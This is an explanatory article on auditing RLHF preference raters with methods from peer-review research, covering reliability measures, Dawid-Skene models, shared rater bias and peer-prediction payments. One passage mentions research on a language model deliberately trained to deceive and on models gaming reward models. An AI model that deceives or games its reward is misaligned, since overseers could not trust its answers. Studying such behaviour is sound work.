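# Auditing human preference raters with the methods used to test peer review

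## What preference raters do, and what it means for a rater to be reliable

A preference rater is someone a company pays or asks to judge which of two answers from a language model is better. Developers collect thousands of these choices and train the model on them, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If a rater prefers the worse answer because of haste or a factual mistake, there is no answer key to expose the error.

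Peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers and grant proposals, has had the same difficulty for much longer. Researchers studying it have sent one proposal to two sets of reviewers, planted errors in manuscripts to see who would catch them, and followed papers for years to see what became of them. Each of these methods has a counterpart for preference raters. Neither field has settled whether comparing a judge with other judges, or with later results, can show that the judge is unreliable when those other judges or results may themselves be biased.

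### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why they feel tired and have trouble concentrating. One answer sends the user straight to a doctor and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. Another says the user is perfectly healthy and recommends relaxing and getting enough sleep. The rater picks one, usually with little instruction beyond the question of which answer is better. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use an example like this to show how much the choice leaves to the rater. Raters have reason to pick the first answer if they care most about getting people to an expert, or the second if they care most about not frightening them.

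The dataset stores each comparison as a record with four parts, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write as $(x, y_1, y_2, Z)$ in *How Humans Help LLMs*. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and the label $Z$ is 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 if the rater preferred the second. The dataset usually leaves out the rater's reasons.

Developers then train a reward model on many such records. This is typically a language model that they have altered to put out a single number, a score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

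$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If the reward model scores the first answer 2 and the second 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of raters would choose the first answer. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 3 means about 95% would choose the higher-scored answer.

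Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices more probable. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater made. With a gap of 1, that is 0.31 if the rater picked the first answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the second. The unexpected label also pushes on the gap about 2.7 times as hard as the expected one. If many raters judged this one pair, and the reward model could fit it in isolation, the pushes would cancel when the predicted probability matched the raters' actual split. A gap of 1 is therefore the model's way of storing the fact that 73% of raters went one way. (A real reward model has to fit all its pairs with one set of parameters, so it never matches each split exactly.)

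Liu and colleagues model a careless rater as one who, on any given pair, either pays attention or flips a coin. Take a pair on which 90% of attentive raters prefer the first answer, a gap of 2.2. If three labels in ten are coin flips, the first answer's share drops to 78% and the gap to about 1.3. The first answer is still ahead, and more labels will make the estimate of the gap more precise. A habit shared by many raters is more dangerous because it can reverse the gap, and more labels from the same people then only reinforce the wrong order in the reward model.

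In the last step the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. One rater's opinion about a tired user can therefore affect answers to questions that no rater ever saw. A variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA uses a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement as text. NVIDIA chose it because, it says, such models generalise better than traditional Bradley-Terry ones and are harder for the language model to game. NVIDIA trains the reward model to match the rankings and helpfulness scores in its data, and labels those rankings "ground truth" in the training formula, though many of them began as a rater's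 opinion.

### What human labels still do in 2026

Raters' choices are now one training signal among several. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically, for instance against a known solution, and reward the model for correct ones. For open-ended tasks, they can write a list of explicit criteria, called a rubric, and have another language model grade each answer against it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes both methods and notes that the rubric method depends heavily on the grader's quality. A language model can also compare answers in place of a rater, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where it judges them against written principles.

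NVIDIA is unusually open about how it uses human preferences in training. The main stage of reinforcement learning for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) used automatically checkable rewards. A software engineering stage came next, followed by RLHF to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. The preference data for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) included HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons by human raters, and votes from Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers.

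The largest laboratories publish less. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that workers from data platforms help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. It gives the aim of post-training as a model whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training data for the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI is the least clear of the three. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company and its vendors create training data, some of it with experienced professionals, but does not list preference labels as a category. Neither summary gives the number of such labels or their weight in training. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) concludes that most providers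 still depend heavily on RLHF and criticises how little they disclose about it.

The case for keeping human raters is clearest where nobody can write an automatic check. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends preference pairs for subjective preferences "that are hard to define by using specific labels". As automatic checks take over the questions that have answers, raters are left with those that have none, which makes their work awkward to audit.

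### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent judgements of the same item agree. Validity is the extent to which a judgement measures what it is meant to measure. People often confuse the two, but preference raters can agree with one another without measuring what they are meant to measure.

Three raters who always choose the longer answer would agree with one another on every pair and repeat every choice if they saw the same pairs a month later. By any measure of reliability, they would be perfect. But if the longer answer is better in only 55 of 100 pairs, each rater is right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Taking a majority vote wouldn't help, because all three always vote the same way. This example exaggerates a real tendency. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists "verbosity bias" among the common sources of error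 in preference data, since longer answers look more helpful. NVIDIA's recipe for Nemotron-Cascade 2 adjusts rewards for length and adds a bonus for conciseness, which suggests that its engineers expect the problem too.

A rater can be diligent and consistent but still judge by a different criterion from the one the developer had in mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. The first rater, shown the same pairs twice, may well give the same honest answers both times, so repeating the question will never reveal the mismatch. Detecting it requires finding out how the rater understands the instructions.

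Unreliability limits how valid a rater's judgments can be. A rater who judges six pairs in ten perfectly and flips a coin on the other four will be right about 80% of the time. Raters may choose at random without acting in bad faith. Liu and colleagues mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as causes, and Ghafouri and colleagues add that a rater may have no preference to report. They draw on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues correlated only weakly. Many respondents seemed to have no settled view and to have given one only because they were asked. A rater who has to choose between two routine greetings may also have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that many comparisons, especially those where one answer is clearly better, probably rest on stable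 preferences.

### Two measures of reliability

Raw agreement flatters raters, since two people who choose at random between two answers will still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the agreement one observes and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. If both raters choose the first answer half the time, then $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Agreement of 73% gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.46, and agreement of 63% gives 0.26. So a drop of ten percentage points in agreement removes more than two fifths of the kappa. One way to picture 0.46 is that the raters agree for a reason on 46% of the pairs and by luck on half of the remaining 54%, which adds up to 73%.

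Chance agreement depends on the raters' habits. If both raters choose whichever answer appears first 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68%, and the same 73% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16. But kappa removes only the agreement that two independent guessers would reach, so the three raters who favor long answers still have a kappa of 1 with one another.

Kappa suits choices between categories. Reviewers of papers and proposals mostly give scores, and for scores the usual measure is single-rater reliability, a form of what statisticians call the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variance in one judge's scores that reflects differences between items on which judges agree:

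$$\text{single-rater reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between items}}{\text{variance between items} + \text{all other variance}}$$

The "other variance" includes differences in reviewers' harshness and taste, as well as noise. Some versions of the coefficient leave out harshness, on the view that it doesn't matter if every reviewer scores every item. Suppose the variance between proposals is 1 and the other variance is 2. Single-rater reliability is then 1/3, which is also the expected correlation between the scores of two random reviewers. Averaging three independent scores for each proposal reduces the other variance to 2/3, and the reliability of the average rises to 0.6.

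The ratio depends on both the judge and the pool of items. If the same reviewers are given only strong proposals, so that the variance between items is 0.25 instead of 1, their reliability falls to 0.11 even though their judgments are no noisier. This effect, called range restriction, makes it risky to compare reliability figures from different pools.

### Why peer review is a plausible template, and where it differs

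Peer review and preference rating pose problems with a similar structure. Editors have no answer key for judging whether a paper is good, so they ask experts, whose time is scarce and who often disagree. The experts' work can be checked by asking other experts, planting a known error in a paper, or waiting to see how the paper fares. A company can check its preference raters in much the same ways.

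Peer review and preference rating are quite different tasks. A reviewer reads a few long documents and writes out reasons, so an editor can discount a report that has obviously misread the paper. A rater compares hundreds of pairs of short responses, and the choices are usually used for training without anyone asking the rater's reasons. HelpSteer3 is one exception. *RightDiff* (2026) notes that the professionals who labelled it also wrote free-form explanations.

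Raters judge many more items than reviewers do, so an auditor can measure each rater's agreement with a standard more precisely. If a judge's true rate of agreement is 73%, an estimate from six papers has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, while an estimate from 300 pairs has a standard error of under 3. A few days' work may therefore be enough to assess a single rater, though it is hard to say much about a single reviewer from one year's reviews.

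Raters are also paid, unlike most journal reviewers. Liu and colleagues treat the rater's situation as a standard problem of hidden effort, because careful rating takes effort that the company can't see directly. They expect people to drift towards random, effort-saving choices if nobody checks. Later results are harder to trace back to individual raters, too. A published paper gathers its own citations, but a trained model reflects the labels of many raters, so its performance is weak evidence about any one of them.

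The most troublesome difference between preference raters and peer reviewers is that raters may disagree and all be right. Reviewers have tastes too, but they are at least supposed to judge the same merit, whereas a question of tone or caution may have no single correct choice. Suppose the population splits 73 to 27 on every pair, and two raters each report their own preference accurately. They will agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. If the majority's favourite is equally likely to appear first or second, their kappa is only 0.21, even though neither rater made a mistake.

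## What agreement with a reference can show about one rater

We set aside differences of taste for now and assume that every pair has one better answer, which a good rater often picks. The auditor still doesn't know which answers are better, and can only compare the rater with a reference, such as another rater, a majority vote or an expert. How useful the comparison is depends mostly on whether the rater and the reference make the same mistakes.

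### The agreement formula

The following derivation uses elementary probability and does not come from a published study. Suppose the rater picks the better of two answers with probability $a$ and the reference is right with probability $p$. Because there are only two answers, they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the first happens with probability $ap$ and the second with probability $(1-a)(1-p)$.

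If their errors are related, let $c$ be the covariance, meaning the amount by which the probability that both are right exceeds $ap$. Since $a$ and $p$ stay fixed, every extra pair on which both are right brings an extra pair on which both are wrong. The covariance therefore counts twice:

$$P(\text{agree}) = ap + (1-a)(1-p) + 2c = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,a + 2c$$

Take the case of unrelated errors first, so that $c = 0$. Agreement is then a straight line in the rater's accuracy, and it slopes upwards whenever $p$ is above one half. Against a reference that is right 70% of the time, a rater who is right 80% of the time agrees on 62% of pairs, and a rater who is right 70% of the time agrees on 58%. The reference gets three pairs in ten wrong and still puts the two raters in the correct order. Any reference better than chance will do this, given enough pairs. (One that is worse than chance ranks everybody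 backwards.)

Comparing raters against a poor reference takes more data. The ten-point difference in accuracy has shrunk to a four-point difference in agreement, and if each rater judges a separate sample, each must judge about 1,200 pairs before that difference is twice its standard error. With a perfect reference, each would need only about 150 pairs.

Shared error is a worse problem because more data does not reduce it. Suppose the weaker rater tends to make a few of the same errors as the reference, so that $c = 0.02$. That rater agrees with the reference on 58% + 4% = 62% of pairs, exactly as often as the better rater. In 100 pairs, the covariance adds two on which both are right and two on which both are wrong. The correlation between the two sets of errors is about 0.10, which most people would call weak, but any higher correlation would rank the weaker rater above the better one.

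In general, the covariance that produces a tie is the difference in accuracy multiplied by $(p - 0.5)$. For the same two raters:

| Accuracy of the reference | Agreement of the better rater | Covariance that lets the weaker rater tie | As an error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 62% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.04 | 0.29 |

A more accurate reference separates the raters more widely, and it must share more error with a rater before the ranking is wrong. But even at 90% accuracy, an error correlation of 0.3 is enough to rank the wrong rater first.

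The covariance can also be negative, in which case agreement understates how accurate a good rater is. Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time, a reference is right 70% of the time, and their errors never coincide. They are both right on half the pairs and never both wrong, so they agree 50% of the time, the same rate expected from flipping a coin. Yet the company should most want to keep this rater, because the rater is right on every pair the reference gets wrong.

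Cohen's kappa does not remove the shared error. If both judges choose the first answer half the time, kappa equals $(2a-1)(2p-1) + 4c$, and the shared-error term $4c$ is twice as large as in raw agreement.

### When the majority shares a habit

Auditors often use the raters' majority vote as the reference. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, the longer answer is the better one in 70. Four raters always pick the longer answer, and a fifth reads carefully and always picks the better one, so the majority vote always goes to the longer answer. The careful rater agrees with the majority on 70 pairs, and the other four agree with it on all 100. Since the careful rater is right on every pair and the others are right on only 70, the most accurate rater gets the lowest agreement score.

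A common precaution is to leave out a rater's own vote when computing the majority. Here it changes nothing, because three raters who favor length still outvote the careful one. Average agreement between pairs of raters is no better, at 70% for the careful rater and 92.5% for each of the others. If the company dismissed the rater with the lowest score, average agreement across the team would rise from 88% to 100%, and quality control would appear to have worked.

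The formula also applies to this case. The majority is right on 70% of pairs, and each length-lover makes the same errors as the majority, which gives $c = 0.21$, the largest value possible at that accuracy. The careful rater makes no errors, so shares none with the majority. The team's only information about quality beyond length comes from the 30 pairs where the careful rater disagrees with all the others.

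### Estimating the raters and the answers together

A majority vote treats every rater as equally good. A better approach would give more weight to good raters, but identifying them seems to require the right answers first. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for medical records, where several observers may record different things about a patient and nobody knows the true response. Their method goes back and forth between the two unknowns:

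1. Guess the true label of every item, usually from the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each rater's confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true label.
3. Use the matrices to work out afresh how probable each label is for every item, so that raters who seem accurate count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

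Step 3 is Bayes' rule. If $\pi_t$ is the overall share of items whose true label is $t$, and $C^{(j)}_{t,k}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives label $k$ when the truth is $t$, then the probability that item $i$ has true label $t$ is

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave. Say one rater has an estimated accuracy of 90% and two others have 60%, and the first prefers answer A while the other two prefer B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, or a probability of 80%. One good rater has outvoted two mediocre ones.

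The raters' probabilities can be multiplied together only if the raters' answers are independent given the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption of the model. It means that $c = 0$ for every pair of raters. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) spells out that the model also requires each rater to behave the same way throughout and to respond to an item only through its true label. An easy item and a hard item with the same true label are therefore interchangeable.

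The five raters above badly violate the independence assumption. Starting from the majority vote, the procedure gives the length-lovers perfect matrices and the careful rater an accuracy of 70%. It then recomputes the labels, gets the same ones, and stops. If it started from the correct labels, it would stop there too, since a rater with a perfect matrix overrides everyone else. Both sets of labels are self-consistent, but the model fits the wrong set much better, because that set implies 30 errors by one rater, while the correct set implies 30 by each of four. A better starting point or more computing therefore wouldn't fix the method.

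### Dawid-Skene on real preference data

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to two public datasets, MultiPref and part of HelpSteer2. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, some of them domain experts, with four judgements per comparison. The part of HelpSteer2 has 11,824 comparisons with up to six judgements each. The researchers allowed three labels, one for each answer and one for a tie. They scored each annotator by averaging the diagonal entries of the annotator's confusion matrix, which are the probabilities of giving the correct label. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes this as the conventional way to score one annotator from a Dawid-Skene model.

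On MultiPref the scores averaged 0.646, and most fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues traced a long tail below 0.4 mainly to annotators who had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. An auditor who dismissed everyone in the tail would therefore mostly be dismissing annotators whose scores are unreliable. On HelpSteer2 the six scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, with a mean of 0.617.

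These figures average a person's accuracy across the three labels, so they aren't the percentage of pairs that person got right. With three labels, a person who ignores the answers scores one third, not one half. A person who always finds the better answer when there is one, but never declares a tie, gets 1, 1 and 0 on the diagonal and scores 0.667. The average MultiPref annotator, at 0.646, might be fairly inaccurate or might just dislike calling ties, and the score alone can't show which.

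Another problem with the HelpSteer2 scores is that the dataset does not identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues used each judgement's position in the record as a stand-in, so "annotator 3" is whoever filled the fourth slot (they count from zero). They acknowledge this, and argue that the slots differ systematically, since some have higher ratings and others have larger gaps between the two answers. Those differences may be enough to improve training data, but they could come from how the dataset orders its judgements, and the scores do not assess any individual annotator.

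They also suggest that the scores account for difficulty, so that someone who labelled many ambiguous comparisons "will not be unfairly penalized". That claim seems too strong, because the model has one matrix per annotator and no term for the difficulty of a pair, although the tie label may capture some of the ambiguity.

The method then used the scores in training. It relabelled every comparison with its most probable label, dropped the ties, and gave more weight to comparisons on which high-scoring annotators agreed. Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three training methods, and compared the results with training on plain majority labels. They used two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, on which an automatic judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The new method did better in 32 of 36 tests,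 though most gains were modest. With DPO on MultiPref, Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while Qwen's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

The new method produced the largest gains with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model. Training Llama on HelpSteer2 with standard SimPO lowered its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.6% to 12.3%. With the new method, the win rate was 25.6%, still below its score before training.

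It is tempting to read the gains as proof that the method found the unreliable annotators. They are evidence that the relabelled data train these two models better, by the standards of these two benchmarks, in runs with a single random seed. A good deal of the benefit may come from leaving out contested comparisons. The share of ties on MultiPref rose from 12% under majority voting to 29%, which removed about a fifth of the training pairs. (Training time per epoch fell by about a fifth as well, which Huang and colleagues present as a gain in efficiency.)

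They also tested a simpler filter, based on how confident the annotators said they were. It helped less, with a result of 45.2% on Arena-Hard, but it removed only 1,712 of 41,844 judgements (4%), far fewer than the main filter did. A fairer comparison would drop as many pairs as the main filter, choosing those with the closest votes, without estimating any annotator's quality.

Huang and colleagues also did not check the scores against known answers. A modest first check would be whether MultiPref's domain experts score higher than its other annotators. Without such a check, a high score shows only that a person agrees with labels inferred from the people being scored. If most of those people prefer longer responses, annotators who share that preference will score higher.

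### What happens when tests share errors

Medical statisticians have studied this failure in more detail, because they use the same kind of model to judge diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulates four tests, two of which tend to err together on patients who have the disease. It covers 504 combinations of accuracy, disease rate, sample size and strength of dependence, with 1,000 datasets for each, and analyses every dataset as if the tests were independent. This analysis typically overstated the ability of the two linked tests to detect disease, by a median of 9 percentage points and in some settings by nearly 40. It also understated how well the two independent tests cleared healthy patients, which is a milder form of what happens to the careful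 rater.

To detect linked tests, analysts commonly look for pairs that agree more often than the fitted model predicts. In these simulations, that check flagged the linked pair 12.1% of the time and the two unlinked tests 64.9% of the time. The linked tests pull the estimated truth towards themselves, so the model accounts for their agreement but underpredicts agreement between the other two. The check did detect that something was wrong in 74.3% of the fitted models. In an audit of raters, it would be a reasonable way to detect a problem but a very poor way to identify which raters are responsible.

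The alternative is to build the dependence into the model. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests, four of them similar. They found that allowing for shared errors among the four reduced precision only slightly, even when there were no shared errors, and they recommend doing it by default. In their simulations, treating an imperfect reference as perfect made the other tests look at least ten percentage points worse at identifying healthy patients than they were. An auditor who scores raters only against an expert makes the same assumption. Keddie and colleagues knew which four tests were alike, but an auditor has to guess which preference raters share a bias.

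### Errors that come from shared working conditions

Answer length is a familiar possible source of bias shared by raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a less obvious one, which is strain. Raters often work for the same few vendors, on the same schedules, and sometimes with distressing material. If strain makes them favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, many raters may drift in the same direction at once. Checks based on agreement would not remove the drift, because the raters would still agree with one another.

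Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they have no direct evidence that preference raters' choices changed with their psychological state. One of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing content, which only a company with records on individual raters could test. Another, which outsiders could test, is that trained models should show this preference mostly on prompts about distress or loneliness and hardly at all on neutral ones.

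In their illustrative example, if a fifth of labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The shift is small, but it would recur across every pair of the same type, and a reward model would learn it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also show how clustering reduces the amount of evidence. If 1,000 raters fall into groups of 200, and the responses of different raters within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the data are worth about as much as those of 48 independent raters. But a shift of the size they assume would produce a correlation of only about 0.014, even if everyone in a group were under strain at the same moments. The rest of the 0.1 would have to come from some other similarity between the raters. On these numbers, strain could bias a reward model without changing the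 ranking of individual raters much. They note that nobody has measured the actual correlation among preference raters. The ranking in the earlier example breaks down at a correlation of about 0.1.

### Paying raters for agreement

A company could try to make unreliable raters reliable instead of measuring them, for instance by paying them more when they agree with their peers. The US National Science Foundation once ran a trial that rewarded grant reviewers for agreement. But such rewards give a rater who expects to be in the minority a reason to lie.

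Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes meant to overcome this. Nobody checks the answers. The scheme compares a rater's reports with those of others, in such a way that honest effort pays best so long as everyone else is honest too. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed one for pairwise comparisons. Suppose Ana compares answers 1 and 2 and prefers answer 1. That suggests that answer 1 is good and answer 2 is poor. If so, Ben, who compares a third answer with answer 2, will probably prefer the third, and Carla, who compares the third answer with answer 1, will probably prefer answer 1. Coding each report as +1 if the first-named answer wins and −1 if it loses, the scheme pays Ana

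$$s_{\text{Ana}}\,s_{\text{Ben}} - s_{\text{Ana}}\,s_{\text{Carla}}$$

where Ben and Carla each name the third answer first. If both choose as expected, Ana earns 1 + 1 = 2, and would have lost 2 by lying. The second term is there to stop lazy agreement. If all three report +1 without reading anything, the payment is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as the average for flipping coins.

The guarantee assumes that raters' impressions are independent given the true qualities and follow a consistent order, so that someone who sees item 1 as better than item 2 and item 2 as better than item 3 is even more likely to see item 1 as better than item 3. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer scheme, for uses including conference reviewing and RLHF, that pays for agreement between whole rankings. It protects cautious raters better because honesty improves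 the entire distribution of possible payments, not only the average. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) had observed that no existing scheme did this without strong assumptions. The newer scheme also needs independent impressions that are right more often than wrong, and its strongest guarantee holds only if raters cannot coordinate on some outside labelling of the items.

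Length is almost such a labelling. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that earlier guarantees assumed that each person has only one piece of information about an item. Students who grade essays can all see length and formatting at a glance. Gao and colleagues prove that if a scheme relies on the reports alone, without advance knowledge of how people's impressions are distributed, it cannot guarantee that honest effort always brings everyone the highest reward.

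Ana's payment scheme can give raters nearly three times as much for ignoring quality as for reading carefully, even though ignoring quality takes less work. If all three raters always choose the longer answer, their reports follow a perfectly consistent order, and each earns 0.67 per comparison on average. If all three read carefully and each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, each earns 0.24.

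People do find such outcomes, at least in experiments. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in which participants could see what each combination of reports would earn. They soon settled on false reports that paid better, and people with no incentive to be truthful reported more honestly than they did. The experiment was not much like rating, though, because participants had many rounds to coordinate and honesty took no effort. Gao and colleagues count several other experiments in which people reported truthfully.

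They recommend the simpler approach of comparing a random share of each person's reports with those of a trusted evaluator and paying a flat rate for the rest. They prove that this needs fewer trusted evaluations than the peer-prediction schemes they examined would need to make honesty the best outcome for everyone. It works much like the gold questions that companies mix into raters' ordinary work.

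*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models themselves. It scores a model's answer by how much the answer helps a second, weaker model predict the answers of others. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when it was deliberately trained to deceive. The paper's theorems do not cover collusion, and a shared habit among human raters has the same effect as collusion even if nobody plans it.

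*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) explains that peer prediction aims to draw out people's true observations, "whatever they are". Even a perfect scheme would therefore not correct a rater who sincerely thinks that longer answers are better, because that rater is already reporting honestly.

### Reducing the effect of shared error

An auditor can do something about shared error, though each remedy requires some outside knowledge about where the errors come from.

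The simplest remedy is to use several references with different weaknesses. In the example of the five raters, a second reference might be a specialist who checks facts against sources, is right on 80% of pairs, and makes errors unrelated to length. The careful rater would agree with the specialist 80% of the time and the length-lovers would agree 62% of the time, which restores the correct order. A rater who does well against the crowd and badly against the specialist deserves a closer look. It is hard to know whether the references' weaknesses really differ. A language model used as a judge may have learned the raters' taste for length if its developer trained it on human preferences, so it may not be an independent reference. If two references disagree about a rater, the disagreement doesn't show which of them is right.

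A second remedy is to choose pairs in which the suspected bias can't affect the choice. The auditor could give raters pairs of equally long responses, so that length can't produce agreement. If the four raters who favor longer responses then choose at random, their agreement with one another drops from 100% to 50%, which is strong evidence that length was all they had in common.

Matched pairs would still not identify a lone careful rater. If one person reads the answers and four flip coins, any two raters agree half the time, so the careful rater's scores look like the rest. At least two careful raters would be needed, and they would stand out by agreeing with each other. Matching also controls only for biases that somebody has thought of. And equal-length answers may be closer in quality than ordinary pairs, in which case agreement will fall through range restriction even among raters who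 never cared about length. The useful comparison is therefore between raters on the same matched pairs, or between one rater's fall in agreement and everyone else's.

The third remedy comes from medicine. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows how to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without knowing who is ill, by giving both tests to the same people in two populations with different rates of disease. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) explains that this works because there are as many independent counts as unknowns. The six unknowns are the disease rate in each population and, for each test, the chance of detecting disease and the chance of clearing a healthy subject. Each population supplies three independent counts from the four possible combinations of results, for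 a total of six.

For raters, "the first answer is better" can take the place of "the patient is ill". An auditor can create the two populations by controlling the order of the answers. In one batch, a stronger model's answer comes first in most pairs, so that the first answer is better in, say, 80% of them. In the other, the order is random. Suppose one rater chooses the first answer in 68% of pairs in the first batch and another does so in 62%, while both choose it in 50% of pairs in the second. Suppose also that they agree with each other on 62% of pairs in each batch.

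To keep the algebra short, assume each rater is equally accurate whichever answer is better. Let $d = 2a - 1$ be a rater's skill, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rater's choices shift between the batches in proportion to $d$, and the shifts are 18 and 12 points, so $d_1/d_2 = 1.5$. The agreement formula with $c = 0$ gives $0.62 = (1 + d_1 d_2)/2$, so $d_1 d_2 = 0.24$. Hence $d_1 = 0.6$ and $d_2 = 0.4$. The auditor can therefore work out that the raters are right 80% and 70% of the time without knowing which answer is better in any pair.

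The design is somewhat resistant to shared error. If the two raters' errors had a covariance of 0.02, they would agree on 66% of pairs, and the same calculation would put their accuracies at 85% and 73%. Both figures would be too high, but their order would be right because the order comes from the shifts between the batches, not from agreement.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three assumptions: the populations must differ in their rate of disease, the tests must have the same properties in both, and the tests' errors must be independent given the truth. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the approach can perform very poorly when the rates are similar. For instance, the rate would not shift between two batches in random order, so they would give no information about which rater is better. More raters or more batches supply extra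 counts that an analyst can use to estimate shared errors, but Okkaoglu and colleagues caution that a model that includes every possible link between errors typically has no unique solution.

How the auditor makes the batches can also bring back the earlier problem. If the stronger model writes longer answers, a rater who looks only at length will respond to the change of batch at least as strongly as one who reads the answers, and will wrongly appear skilled in the calculation.

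There are other reasons to doubt that a rater's accuracy stays the same across batches, as Hui and Walter's approach requires. Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, extend the approach to software classifiers working on unlabelled streams of data. A classifier at least applies the same rule to every item, whereas people and language models may not. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the material it reads, so error rates measured on one AI agent's work do not in general carry over to another's. It recommends checking a random sample directly, and reporting a set of possible rankings where the evidence does not support a single one.

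The agreement formula gives a rough version of that rule for raters. If an auditor can't rule out shared error of up to $c = 0.02$ with the reference, a difference in agreement of less than four percentage points doesn't show which of two raters is better, however many pairs they have judged.

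## Experiments that had grant proposals and papers reviewed twice

Research funders and conferences have several times sent the same work to two separate sets of reviewers. The results show how often capable people disagree when they judge the same thing independently. An auditor needs a rough estimate of that rate before treating a rater's disagreement with a reference as a sign of a problem.

### NSF's 150 proposals

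The US National Science Foundation (NSF) asks outside experts to rate grant proposals by mail. In the late 1970s the sociologists Jonathan Cole and Stephen Cole took 150 proposals that NSF had recently decided on, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. NSF had funded half of the proposals in each field. Working with a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, the Coles sent each proposal to about four new reviewers, who used the same scale as the original reviewers, from 10 (poor) to 50 (excellent).

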